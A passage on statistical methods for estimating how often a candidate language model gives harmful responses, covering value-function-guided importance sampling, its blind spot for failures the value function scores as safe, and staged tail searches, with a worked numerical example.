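$$q(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{U(s,a)}{U(s)}$$

where $U(s,a)$ is the probability after adding token $a$ to the text $s$. Every response would then be harmful, and its weight would be exactly $U(x)$, the prompt's harm rate, because the intermediate values cancel. One sample would give the right answer, although anyone with a perfect value function would already know it. With an approximate value function the weights still correct the estimate, as long as the sampler can produce every harmful response that the candidate can.

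The difficult case is an unseen failure that the value function rates highly, so it looks safe. Suppose the candidate gives a familiar kind of harmful response once in 10,000 attempts and an unfamiliar kind, like the reworded answer C, just as often. A developer draws 5,000 samples from the candidate and 5,000 from a sampler that produces only the familiar kind. About 5,000 samples will show the familiar harm, enough to estimate its rate very accurately. But there is a 61% chance that none will show the unfamiliar kind. In that case, the estimated overall rate of harm would be half the true rate, with an apparent margin of error of only about 2%.

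If all 10,000 samples had come from the candidate, the chance of missing the unfamiliar kind would have been 37%, so guidance from the value function made this failure harder to find. The estimate is still correct on average over many repetitions, because any unfamiliar failure that appears counts double. If every sample came from the guided sampler, the unfamiliar kind would never appear, however many samples the developer took.

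Searching in stages has a similar limit. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a search that starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most severe behavior, generates variations on them and repeats. If each stage keeps the worst 10%, four stages reach behavior with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The search found excessively long or repetitive output in 12 models, with as few as 200 evaluations.

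Eshra and colleagues draw their prompts from an artificial distribution, and they state that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use. Length and repetition also increase gradually, so each stage of the search can build on the last. But we can infer from the method that scores would not guide the search toward a harmful answer that scores as harmless until it is complete.

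A developer can limit the damage from a misleading value function by reserving part of the budget for ordinary random samples and reporting their result separately. The upper limit on the failure rate from those samples does not depend on the value function, so it also covers failures that the value function scores as safe, provided the grader recognizes them.
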